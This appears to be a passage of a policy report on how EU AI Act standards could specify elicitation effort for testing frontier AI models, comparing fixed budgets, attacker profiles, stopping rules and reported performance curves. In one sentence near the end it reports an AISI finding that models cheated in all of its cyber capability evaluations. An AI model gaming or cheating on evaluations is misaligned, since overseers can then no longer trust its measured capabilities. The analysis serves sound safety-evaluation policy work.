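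Some of the delay arose because work started in May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. The European Commission also ruled out saving time by using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management systems, to support Article 17, because its concept of "risk" differed too much from the Act's. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. A request on model testing would start from a finished law, but arguments about detail would probably be worse, because the right level of detail is the main point of disagreement.

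The first standard under the Cyber Resilience Act came faster. The Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, such as routers and password managers. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission requested standards in February 2025, and the first one appeared on 18 November 2026. It took 21 months from request to publication, compared with about 38 months from request to adoption for EN 18286. Lawmakers had already finished the Cyber Resilience Act when the Commission made its request, which probably explains part of the difference.

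However, that first standard sets out generic principles for managing cybersecurity. More than 30 others are still in preparation, including those with detailed requirements for particular products. EN 18286 also covers how a company organises its work. The general text came first in both cases, so neither case is good evidence of how long a committee would need to agree on a number of attempts or a computing budget.

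If the Commission requested a testing standard in December 2026 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the standard would gain legal effect in May 2030. If the work took as long as the first Cyber Resilience Act standard, plus three months for citation, the standard would gain legal effect in December 2028.

### Why lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. No standard under the Act had legal effect by then. Regulation 2026/1744 delayed these rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into products with their own EU safety law by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original deadlines.

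In the recitals, the European Union's lawmakers named the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. They also blamed member states' delays in setting up authorities and conformity assessment. Companies could legally have complied without a standard, but lawmakers still preferred to wait, which shows how much influence a voluntary standard can have.

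They did not do the same for general-purpose models. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. If a testing standard came late, developers would therefore still have to test, but without a presumption of conformity. The Commission is also under less pressure to hurry, because developers can use the Code of Practice in the meantime.

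### How far models move in 41 months

GPT-4 had been out for about two months when the Commission issued its first request, and it had no reasoning mode for testers to switch on or off. By May 2026 the leading models had reasoning modes and could use tools inside elaborate scaffolds. A committee that wrote a detailed test protocol in 2023 would have left out some of the settings that now matter most.

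The length of tasks that models can complete gives a rough measure of this change. METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. METR's estimate is old for this field, so the table also includes a faster and a slower pace.

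| Doubling time | Growth in 21 months | Growth in 41 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 38 times | About 1,200 times |
| 7 months | 8 times | 58 times |
| 12 months | 3.4 times | 11 times |

AISI found that token needs grow roughly in proportion to task length. Suppose a budget of one million tokens was just enough for the longest tasks a model could do at the time of the request. At METR's seven-month pace, the committee would need about 58 million tokens by the time the standard had legal effect. This is only an illustration, because newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task and a trend in software tasks may not hold for biology. But even at the slowest pace in the table, the original budget would be too small by a factor of eleven.

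### How published tests fall behind

A committee that relied on published research would start from evidence that was already old. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the language models tested in academic papers trail the best models. They searched a database for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. They compared the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index of overall capability from the research group Epoch AI.

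The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best, and this gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

These figures depend heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated the date. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of the others. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful in choosing models, so this smaller figure does not prove the larger one wrong, but it does make the size of the gap less certain than the direction of the result.

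The audit covers academic papers, mostly about uses such as medicine, law and education. A developer testing its own new model before release has no reason to test an old one, so this part of the lag would not affect its evaluation under Article 55. But the developer could still use outdated prompts or tools. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, only 21.2% said whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. A committee could not use results from the rest to decide how much computing a test needs, because it would not know whether reasoning was on.

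Small shortfalls in several test settings can also compound. If nine parts of a test set-up each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, the test will show only 39% of what the model can do. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that the effects are not really independent, since good scaffolding, for example, can make up for a weak prompt. Even so, a committee that compromised slightly on attempts, tools and computing power might end up with a much weaker test than any one of those compromises would produce.

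The audit is also limited because its researchers did not repeat any of the tests with newer models. A paper that tested an old model can still be right, so the researchers cannot say how many of the published conclusions would change.

### What goes out of date and what lasts

In a standard, too, a requirement can stay valid while the technique that serves it changes, as with the rule on small parts in toys. A duty to match the effort of a determined misuser would have made sense for GPT-4 and still makes sense for models released this year, but a limit of one million tokens would have become outdated.

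The long drafting period is therefore a strong argument against setting a number at the start and never revising it, but a much weaker one against testing standards in general.

A figure in a standard could also be much newer than the 41 months suggest, because a committee could agree on the structure of a clause first and fill in the figure last. If JTC 21 had added a token budget to EN 18286 just before adoption, the figure would have been three months old when the standard gained legal effect. At a seven-month doubling time, tasks would have grown by about a third, which a modest safety margin could have covered.

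A figure chosen just before the public enquiry would have been nearly a year old, and tasks would have grown about threefold. After citation, the figure keeps ageing until someone revises it. Flawed tests in other fields took about four years or more to correct, so how long a revision takes may matter more than how long the first edition takes.

### Four faster routes

The standards bodies could amend a single clause of a standard, such as the one that sets a token budget, instead of rewriting the whole text. The amendment would still have to go through enquiry, approval and citation, which took almost a year for EN 18286. On the same schedule, an amendment would be far quicker than a new standard, but too slow for a jump like the one AISI saw in November 2025.

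The Commission could write the figure itself in common specifications once the legal conditions are met. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any for the high-risk rules "at this stage". It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to change but creates no presumption of conformity. If the Commission hesitates to replace standards that are more than a year late, it will probably be even more reluctant to write common specifications for model testing, where it has not yet requested standards.

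Updating the Code of Practice may be the fastest option. The experts took seven months to get from their second draft to the final text, and rewrote the elicitation rules in that time. But an updated Code would still not give a presumption of conformity.

A standard could also refer to a separate list of elicitation techniques that experts keep up to date, much as laboratories testing smart cards use a catalogue of attacks. The list could then change without changing the requirement. This option fits the problem best, but the rules on references may prevent it.

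### Dated references

A standard can make a dated or an undated reference to another document. A dated reference is to a particular edition, such as the March 2027 edition of a list of techniques. An undated reference is to whichever edition is current, so anyone applying the standard has to follow each new edition of the list as soon as it appears.

A living list needs an undated reference, but the Commission generally expects dated ones where a standard relies on another document to meet a legal requirement. Under the reasoning in *James Elliott*, a group of experts that could change the list on its own would be changing EU law without the Commission's check. The expectation is inconvenient, but it protects against changes that weaken the list as well as changes that strengthen it. Developers would probably be well represented among the experts who maintained the list.

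With a dated reference, each new list would need an amendment and a new citation. In the EU's smart-card scheme, the legal step alone took nine months. The question does not arise for the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 because it has no normative references (references to documents that users must follow).

JTC 21 could put the list of techniques in an informative annex or leave the AI Office to publish it. The list would not be binding, so the experts could update it freely. But developers could also ignore a new technique and still claim the presumption of conformity, unless the binding text required them to keep up in some other way.

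The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards could complicate any clause on testing effort. Under the checklist, tests should be reproducible and the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which favours specific numbers over a word such as "adequate". Requirements should also concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. A rule that testers need five engineers and €200,000 of computing looks like a requirement about resources, although a committee could describe the same budget as a condition of the test. The Commission cited EN 18286, which is almost entirely about how a company works, so it evidently does not apply this criterion rigidly.

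### What faster drafting costs

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the AI standards with what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with a target of the fourth quarter of 2026. They also decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, JTC 21 would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

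*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC had already responded to such concerns by pointing out that the experts in the small group were already active in the committee, that the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

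That defence is reasonable for a text that mainly needs editing, but less convincing for a clause on testing effort. If outside researchers showed during the enquiry that a token budget was ten times too low, the committee could still publish it and promise to correct it later. The procedure would save a few months but might give legal effect to a figure that everyone involved knew was wrong. Deferring comments also means the committee has to settle its figures before the enquiry, so a faster procedure could leave them older when they take effect.

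Who is in the drafting group also matters more when the group is smaller. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society, according to Euronews (2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

The European Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of respondents. The questionnaire and the campaigners' count may not cover the same people, since JTC 21's working groups have far more experts than the 143 the campaigners counted. A consultant might also be classed as "independent" in one and as a business representative in the other. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics, and fairly argues that the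 work needs technical knowledge that companies have. This is a dilemma for model testing, because the people who know most about elicitation often work for the developers that would have to pay for it.

### What the Ombudsman found

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. The case ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The call for more openness two days later was therefore a recommendation, not a ruling that the Commission had broken the rules.

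The main dispute was about access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership. The European Commission argued that the Court's 2024 judgment on access does not cover drafts and minutes, and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to such documents.

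Committee minutes would be especially useful for a testing standard. A finished clause might require fifty attempts but not give the committee's reason for rejecting five hundred. The committee might have had evidence that further attempts reveal little, or some members might have objected to the cost. An outsider who wanted to challenge the number would need to know the reason.

### Reforming the system

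The Commission regards slow standard-setting as one of the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work. Speed and broader participation were both on the agenda at a March 2026 hearing described in *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) by the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups. The Commission had planned to propose new rules by the end of September, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, but did so in October.

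ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wants a more limited reform. It accepts that standards should arrive on time but opposes any loss of openness or inclusiveness (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*). It also wants the Commission to have a permanent multidisciplinary team to assess standards, instead of outside consultants. The Commission already relies on its own staff for AI, which may help explain why it cited EN 18286 only three months after the standard was adopted.

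Parliament and member states still have to agree on the proposal, so a request for a testing standard in the near future would probably start under the current rules. Faster approval would also have a limited effect, because EN 18286 would have needed 29 months even if enquiry, approval and citation had taken no time. More of the time would have to be saved in drafting, for example by letting developers use finished parts of a text early, as the Commission proposes, or by asking the committee for a short standard on testing effort alone.

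## Ways to write elicitation effort into a standard, compared

A short standard on testing effort could take one of four forms. It could fix amounts such as the number of attempts, tokens and fine-tuning runs a test needs, or describe an attacker whom the testers must match. It could also require testers to continue until more effort adds little to the score, or require developers to report how the score changes with effort, up to a set minimum level of effort.

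An invented model shows how differently these clauses would work. Suppose its score is the percentage of tasks it solves in a cyberattack test. It scores 20 with one million tokens per attempt and gains 12 points with each tenfold increase:

score = 20 + 12 × log₁₀(tokens in millions)

A score of 50 counts as dangerous. The model reaches it at about 316 million tokens, because gaining 30 more points takes two and a half tenfold increases in tokens. Real curves must flatten eventually, but AISI found roughly this shape in its own cyber tests. Suppose also that a million tokens cost €1.

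### Fixed amounts

A clause with fixed amounts might require five attempts per task, with ten million tokens each, and one fine-tuning run. If fine-tuning makes no difference, the invented model scores 32 and passes.

Requiring a fixed amount of effort provides certainty. A developer can budget for the test in advance, an inspector can check compliance from the logs, and every model faces the same conditions. Fixed amounts also work well where effort matters little. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) considers a raw score good enough if the curve of score against spending is nearly flat and the testers have spent a reasonable amount. If extra spending brings high returns, the measure has to take spending into account. But a test at a single budget cannot show which kind of curve a model has. A model that scores 32 might stay at that score however much more is spent, or it might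 cross the danger line.

A stricter pass mark only partly solves this. If the committee lowered it from 50 to 30, the invented model would fail, but so would a harmless model that scores 32 at any budget. A model that scored 28 and gained 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens would still pass, although it would become dangerous at about 126 million tokens.

The amounts also affect each other. If fine-tuning added 10 points at every budget, the invented model would cross the line at about 46 million tokens instead of 316 million. It would still pass the ten-million-token test, with a score of 42.

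A committee could avoid choosing a number by tying the testing budget to what the provider sells. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. The required effort would rise whenever the provider offered customers a larger budget. However, a user can combine calls, and 400 calls of a million tokens each would use more than 316 million tokens. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that one task can involve hundreds of calls, and that the declaration works only if the provider controls the computers running the model. Someone who downloads an open model can set any budget.

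### An attacker profile

A clause with an attacker profile specifies whom the model should be safe against, which is the real question. The Code of Practice already requires testers to match misusers in elicitation, so a committee would only have to describe those misusers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. These three factors, plus the time an attacker has, would make a good template for the profile.

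Suppose the profile is a skilled programmer who can spend €100 on computing for each attempt. At €1 per million tokens, that buys 100 million tokens, and the invented model passes with a score of 44. At 25 cents, it buys 400 million tokens, and the model fails with 51. The result changes from a pass to a fail at about 32 cents. If prices halved every year, they would reach that level in 20 months, without any change to the model or the clause.

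Developers could fairly complain that such a pass offers little certainty. But the risk would have grown, because the same person could do more harm with the same money, and a fixed token limit would not reflect this. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, an AI risk research institute, the largest useful token budget grows over time while evaluations get cheaper to run. An attacker profile would therefore need to date its prices and require the calculation to be repeated, for instance whenever the price of computing has halved.

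The choice of attacker is harder to settle. The Code's profile of a thief includes a budget of up to €1 million. At €1 per million tokens, that would pay for more than 3,000 attempts of 316 million tokens each, so the invented model would fail immediately. The committee would have to debate which attacker to assume instead of how many tokens to use. That is probably a better debate, since governments and the public can more easily form a view on attackers.

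Skill is also difficult to inspect. A developer can show the testers' qualifications and timesheets, but these do not prove that the testers tried as hard as a motivated criminal would. Common Criteria evaluators face the same problem, and an outside authority oversees their scoring. A standard for AI models would need a similar authority.

### A stopping rule

A stopping rule lets the model's own results determine the budget. The researchers behind *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used a measure that a committee could adopt. If *B* is the largest budget tested, they calculate the remaining growth as:

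*g* = (score at *B* − score at *B*/2) / log₁₀ 2

They call growth weak if *g* is below one percentage point per tenfold increase. For the invented model, *g* is 12 at every budget, so testers would continue past 316 million tokens and discover the danger. The committee would not have needed to predict that number.

The definition of "little" can change whether the model passes. Suppose the standard required testers to stop at the token budget with the lowest cost per success, which is Irregular's measure. If every attempt used its full budget, each success would cost €5 at one million tokens and about €31 at ten million. Testers would stop at one million tokens or earlier, and the model would pass with a score of 20 or less.

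Chance also affects the measure. If only one of the researchers' 355 hacking runs first succeeded in the second half of its budget, *g* would be 0.94 and testing could stop. With two such runs, *g* would be 1.9 and testing would have to continue. That sensitivity is acceptable for describing results, which is how the researchers used the measure, but it makes the measure too fragile to base a legal duty on.

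A committee could require statistical confidence that growth is weak. If the runs are independent, ruling out growth above one point at 95% confidence takes about 1,000 runs without a late success. Ruling out growth above five points takes about 200, which is more realistic.

The researchers warn that a curve may also flatten because of the test set-up, such as time limits, caps on the number of steps or poor handling of long sessions. A developer that wanted to stop early would have little reason to look for these faults, so a plateau should count only after someone has read the failed runs and ruled out such faults.

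Cost is the most practical objection. With 100 tasks and five runs each, testing the invented model would cost €5,000 at ten million tokens per run and €158,000 at 316 million. The developer of a leading model could afford that, but the rule sets no upper limit. AISI estimates that work that would take a person a week can require billions of tokens. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that evaluation costs rise as models use more computing at run time.

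Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also describes ways to save money. Researchers cut the computing for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. But a correct ranking doesn't provide a model's actual score, which a regulator needs to know whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends repeat runs once the estimated score is precise or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The tool could quickly confirm that the invented model scores 32 at ten million tokens, but it would not show how the model scores at 316 million. A clause that said "continue until the result is stable" could mean stable across repeat runs or stable as the token budget grows, and developers would have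 good reason to choose the reading that requires less testing. AISI also warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

### A reported curve with a minimum

The fourth type of clause would require the developer to report scores at several budgets, for example one, ten and 100 million tokens. The invented model would score 20, 32 and 44, and plotting these scores would show the trend. AISI recommends reporting curves, especially when performance may still be rising.

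A curve of results at different compute budgets helps assess attackers with different resources. The inference-compute researchers note that results at large budgets show what well-resourced people could achieve, while results at small budgets show how accessible a capability is. If compute prices fell, the AI Office could use the same curve to find what a given sum would now achieve, as long as the testing had covered large enough budgets.

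Beyond the tested range, the curve is only a forecast. Suppose the score at one million tokens is still 20, but the true gain could be anywhere from 10 to 15 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The invented model would then cross the danger line between 100 million and one billion tokens. AISI is working on ways to forecast such results from cheaper runs but still lists this as an open question.

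A duty to report also does not require the developer to act on a rising curve. The developer could submit the three scores, promise to monitor the situation and release the model. A committee could require developers whose curve is still rising at the minimum budget either to test further or to apply the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. This would sometimes burden developers of harmless models, but they could remove the burden by testing more.

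The standard would also have to specify the conditions under which developers measure the curve, such as which tools the model has and whether it is told when an answer is wrong. Otherwise, developers could choose the conditions that gave the flattest curve. Testers would still have to read the transcripts, because a score can rise when the model finds a way around the task. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

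The table compares the four clauses on the invented model.

| Clause | Largest budget tested | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of ten million tokens | 10 million | 32 | Pass |
| Attacker with €100 per attempt, at €1 per million tokens | 100 million | 44 | Pass |
| The same attacker, at €0.25 per million tokens | 400 million | 51 | Fail |
| Stopping rule with a limit of one point per tenfold increase | More than 316 million | Above 50 | Fail |
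| Reported curve with a minimum of 100 million tokens | 100 million | 20, 32 and 44 | Still rising, so the developer must test further or add safeguards |

A reported curve fits the standards system best, because a committee can specify how to measure it and leave the Commission or the developer's own framework to set the level that counts as dangerous. The minimum effort is still a fixed amount and will become outdated. An outdated minimum would do less harm here, though, because a curve that was still rising would show that the minimum was too low.

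### Published protocols as raw material

All four clauses assume that testers use each token well, and a standard could draw on published protocols to specify how. METR (2024) wrote guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities on a set of test tasks. Under these guidelines, testers first improve the model's set-up on separate practice tasks and sort its failures by cause.

"Spurious" failures, such as refusals, software bugs and giving up with plenty of tokens left, have an easy, general fix. "Real" failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" are failures that are easy to fix for one task, but the fix may cause problems on others.

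Testers have to remove every spurious failure. They can stop work on the practice tasks once they have also addressed all other major types of failure, or the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. In the final test, they must either fix any remaining spurious failure and continue or repeat the run, or count the run as a success. A committee should consider copying the option of counting these runs as successes, because a developer that left refusals in place would then get a higher danger score instead of a lower one.

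METR lists wrongly set token limits among the bugs to fix. If the invented model failed tasks only because it reached its limit of ten million tokens, a reviewer could reasonably ask for a repeat with a higher limit. But its guidelines do not explain how to choose the limit, so they would supplement a rule on budgets rather than replace it.

The guidelines also make the work easier to check. A third party can read the transcripts and confirm that the testers have explained each failure. The testers must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would later test this declaration by trying to beat their result. A standard could require this for a sample of models.

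METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as expected. The choice of five causes is therefore a weak basis for a legal minimum. METR designed the guidelines for autonomous capabilities, but suggests in an example evaluation protocol from the same month (METR, 2024) that they could help with any evaluation that depends on what a model can do.

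AISI's own teams use its elicitation protocol as a checklist. It covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing serious failures and trying the prompting techniques that could improve results. Researchers report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, which would be valuable in a standard because it shows how widely the testers searched.

AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats the more creative parts as evolving norms. A committee could make the scientific parts binding, since an inspector can check whether a baseline exists, and put advice on prompts in a non-binding annex. Both protocols are meant for evaluators who want to find a model's limits. They would need adapting for a standard, because a developer that wants a low score may put less effort into following the same list.

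### When detailed rules are worth their cost

The legal economist Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to decide how much a committee should settle in advance. It compares laws whose content lawmakers fix beforehand with laws whose content courts or officials decide afterwards. Kaplow calls the second kind "standards", but they are closer to an open duty, such as driving at a reasonable speed, than to a technical standard.

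Detailed rules usually cost more to write, while open-ended duties cost more each time someone has to work out what they require. Detail is therefore worth more when the same question comes up often. If a detailed testing standard cost €3 million to write and saved developers and officials €100,000 per evaluation, it would pay for itself after 30 evaluations.

The Code's drafters expected very few evaluations. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for models with systemic risk. If each released two models a year, the standard would take one to three years to break even. If the committee had to redo the work every year at the same cost, the standard would break even only with 15 providers. Detailed rules are therefore poorly suited to a small, fast-changing market.

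The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones. If the Commission left the threshold unchanged, the benefits of a detailed standard could outweigh the work of producing it within months.

Detailed rules can be worth the cost of drafting them when the stakes are high. If better testing reduced the chance of a €1 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected benefit would be €10 million, more than three times the cost of writing the standard. With an open duty, it might become clear exactly what was required only after the disaster, when a fine could no longer prevent it. But this argument supports detailed rules only if they are right. If the standard set a bad number, every developer would make the same mistake, whereas developers interpreting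 an open duty might test in different ways, and one of them might find the problem.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires. This benefit may be smaller for large AI developers than for ordinary drivers, because the developers have lawyers and elicitation experts. But they face large fines, so they still have good reason to want certainty. Regulators would benefit too, because judging each company's methods takes scarce technical staff. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

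Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A stopping rule is a good example, because the committee sets the method in advance without choosing a token budget. This could give developers much of the certainty they want without requiring a new budget for every generation of models.

### The safe-harbour problem

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who does a stated minimum. If a standard required testing with ten million tokens, the developer of the invented model could stop there, with a score of 32, and benefit from the presumption of conformity. The standard would discourage the developer from testing at 316 million tokens, because that would cost more and reveal a danger the developer would then have to address.

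Even with a presumption of conformity, Article 55 would still require the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Commission could still request measures, and victims could still sue. This gives the developer some reason to look further than the standard requires, but less than it seems, because the Commission would pay for a large test only if it already suspected a problem, and victims could sue only after being harmed.

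The committee could also limit the protection in the text of the standard. For example, meeting the minimum might not be enough if the developer has evidence that more effort raises the score. If its product team regularly runs the model with 100 million tokens and gets much better results, the developer could not rely on a safety test at 10 million. Such a clause would only require the developer to act on what its own staff already knew, though the developer might still object that it removes the certainty a standard should provide.

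A standard could also reward deeper testing with a smaller safety margin. Suppose developers must add 24 points to a score measured at ten million tokens and 12 points to one measured at 100 million. With the margin added, the invented model would score 56 on both tests and fail. A harmless model that scored 32 at every budget would fail the smaller test with 56 but pass the larger one with 44, so its developer would have a reason to pay for the larger test. The committee would have to base the margins on measured curves, because they would be too small if scores rose more steeply with the token budget than expected.

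The standard would also need regular revision, but amending even a single clause could take almost a year. The committee could therefore schedule increases in the first edition. A minimum of ten million tokens that doubled every six months would reach 320 million after two and a half years, enough to expose the invented model. Each increase would probably not need a new citation, because the Commission would have checked the formula before citing the standard. The schedule would allow more time between revisions but not replace them, since it could still prove too slow or wastefully fast.

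### How prescriptive people want a standard to be

Industry mostly wants freedom to choose its own methods, as Microsoft's and Bitkom's comments on the Code showed. Requiring developers to report a curve would leave them more freedom than a fixed test protocol, but they might still resist the extra reporting.

Some researchers share industry's doubts about detailed rules. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe that regulators require evaluation but deliberately leave it under-specified. They think this is reasonable because the techniques are complicated and change quickly, so prescriptive rules would be fragile and soon obsolete. But they point out that Article 55 leaves providers to define evaluation while experts still disagree about how to do it, and they want test suites, pass marks and grading methods to be open to audit. Their argument is strong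 against a fixed token budget but much weaker against a duty to record and report what testers did.

Other researchers want more precise requirements. The inference-compute researchers ask evaluators to report results across inference budgets, state their test conditions and compare model generations at matched budgets. Caparelli Piochi wants the Code to have technical annexes on declaring and testing inference budgets, and argues that these need no research breakthrough. That seems right for declaring a budget and testing at several levels, but it is harder to decide when a performance curve has truly flattened.

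Civil society groups such as Corporate Europe Observatory and ANEC have focused more on who writes the standards and how openly, but their concerns also apply to how a clause is worded. Developers would have the most influence over a vague clause, because they would interpret it first and outsiders would see little of how they did so. If the clause set a minimum and required developers to publish at least a summary of the curve, outside researchers could challenge both the minimum and the result.
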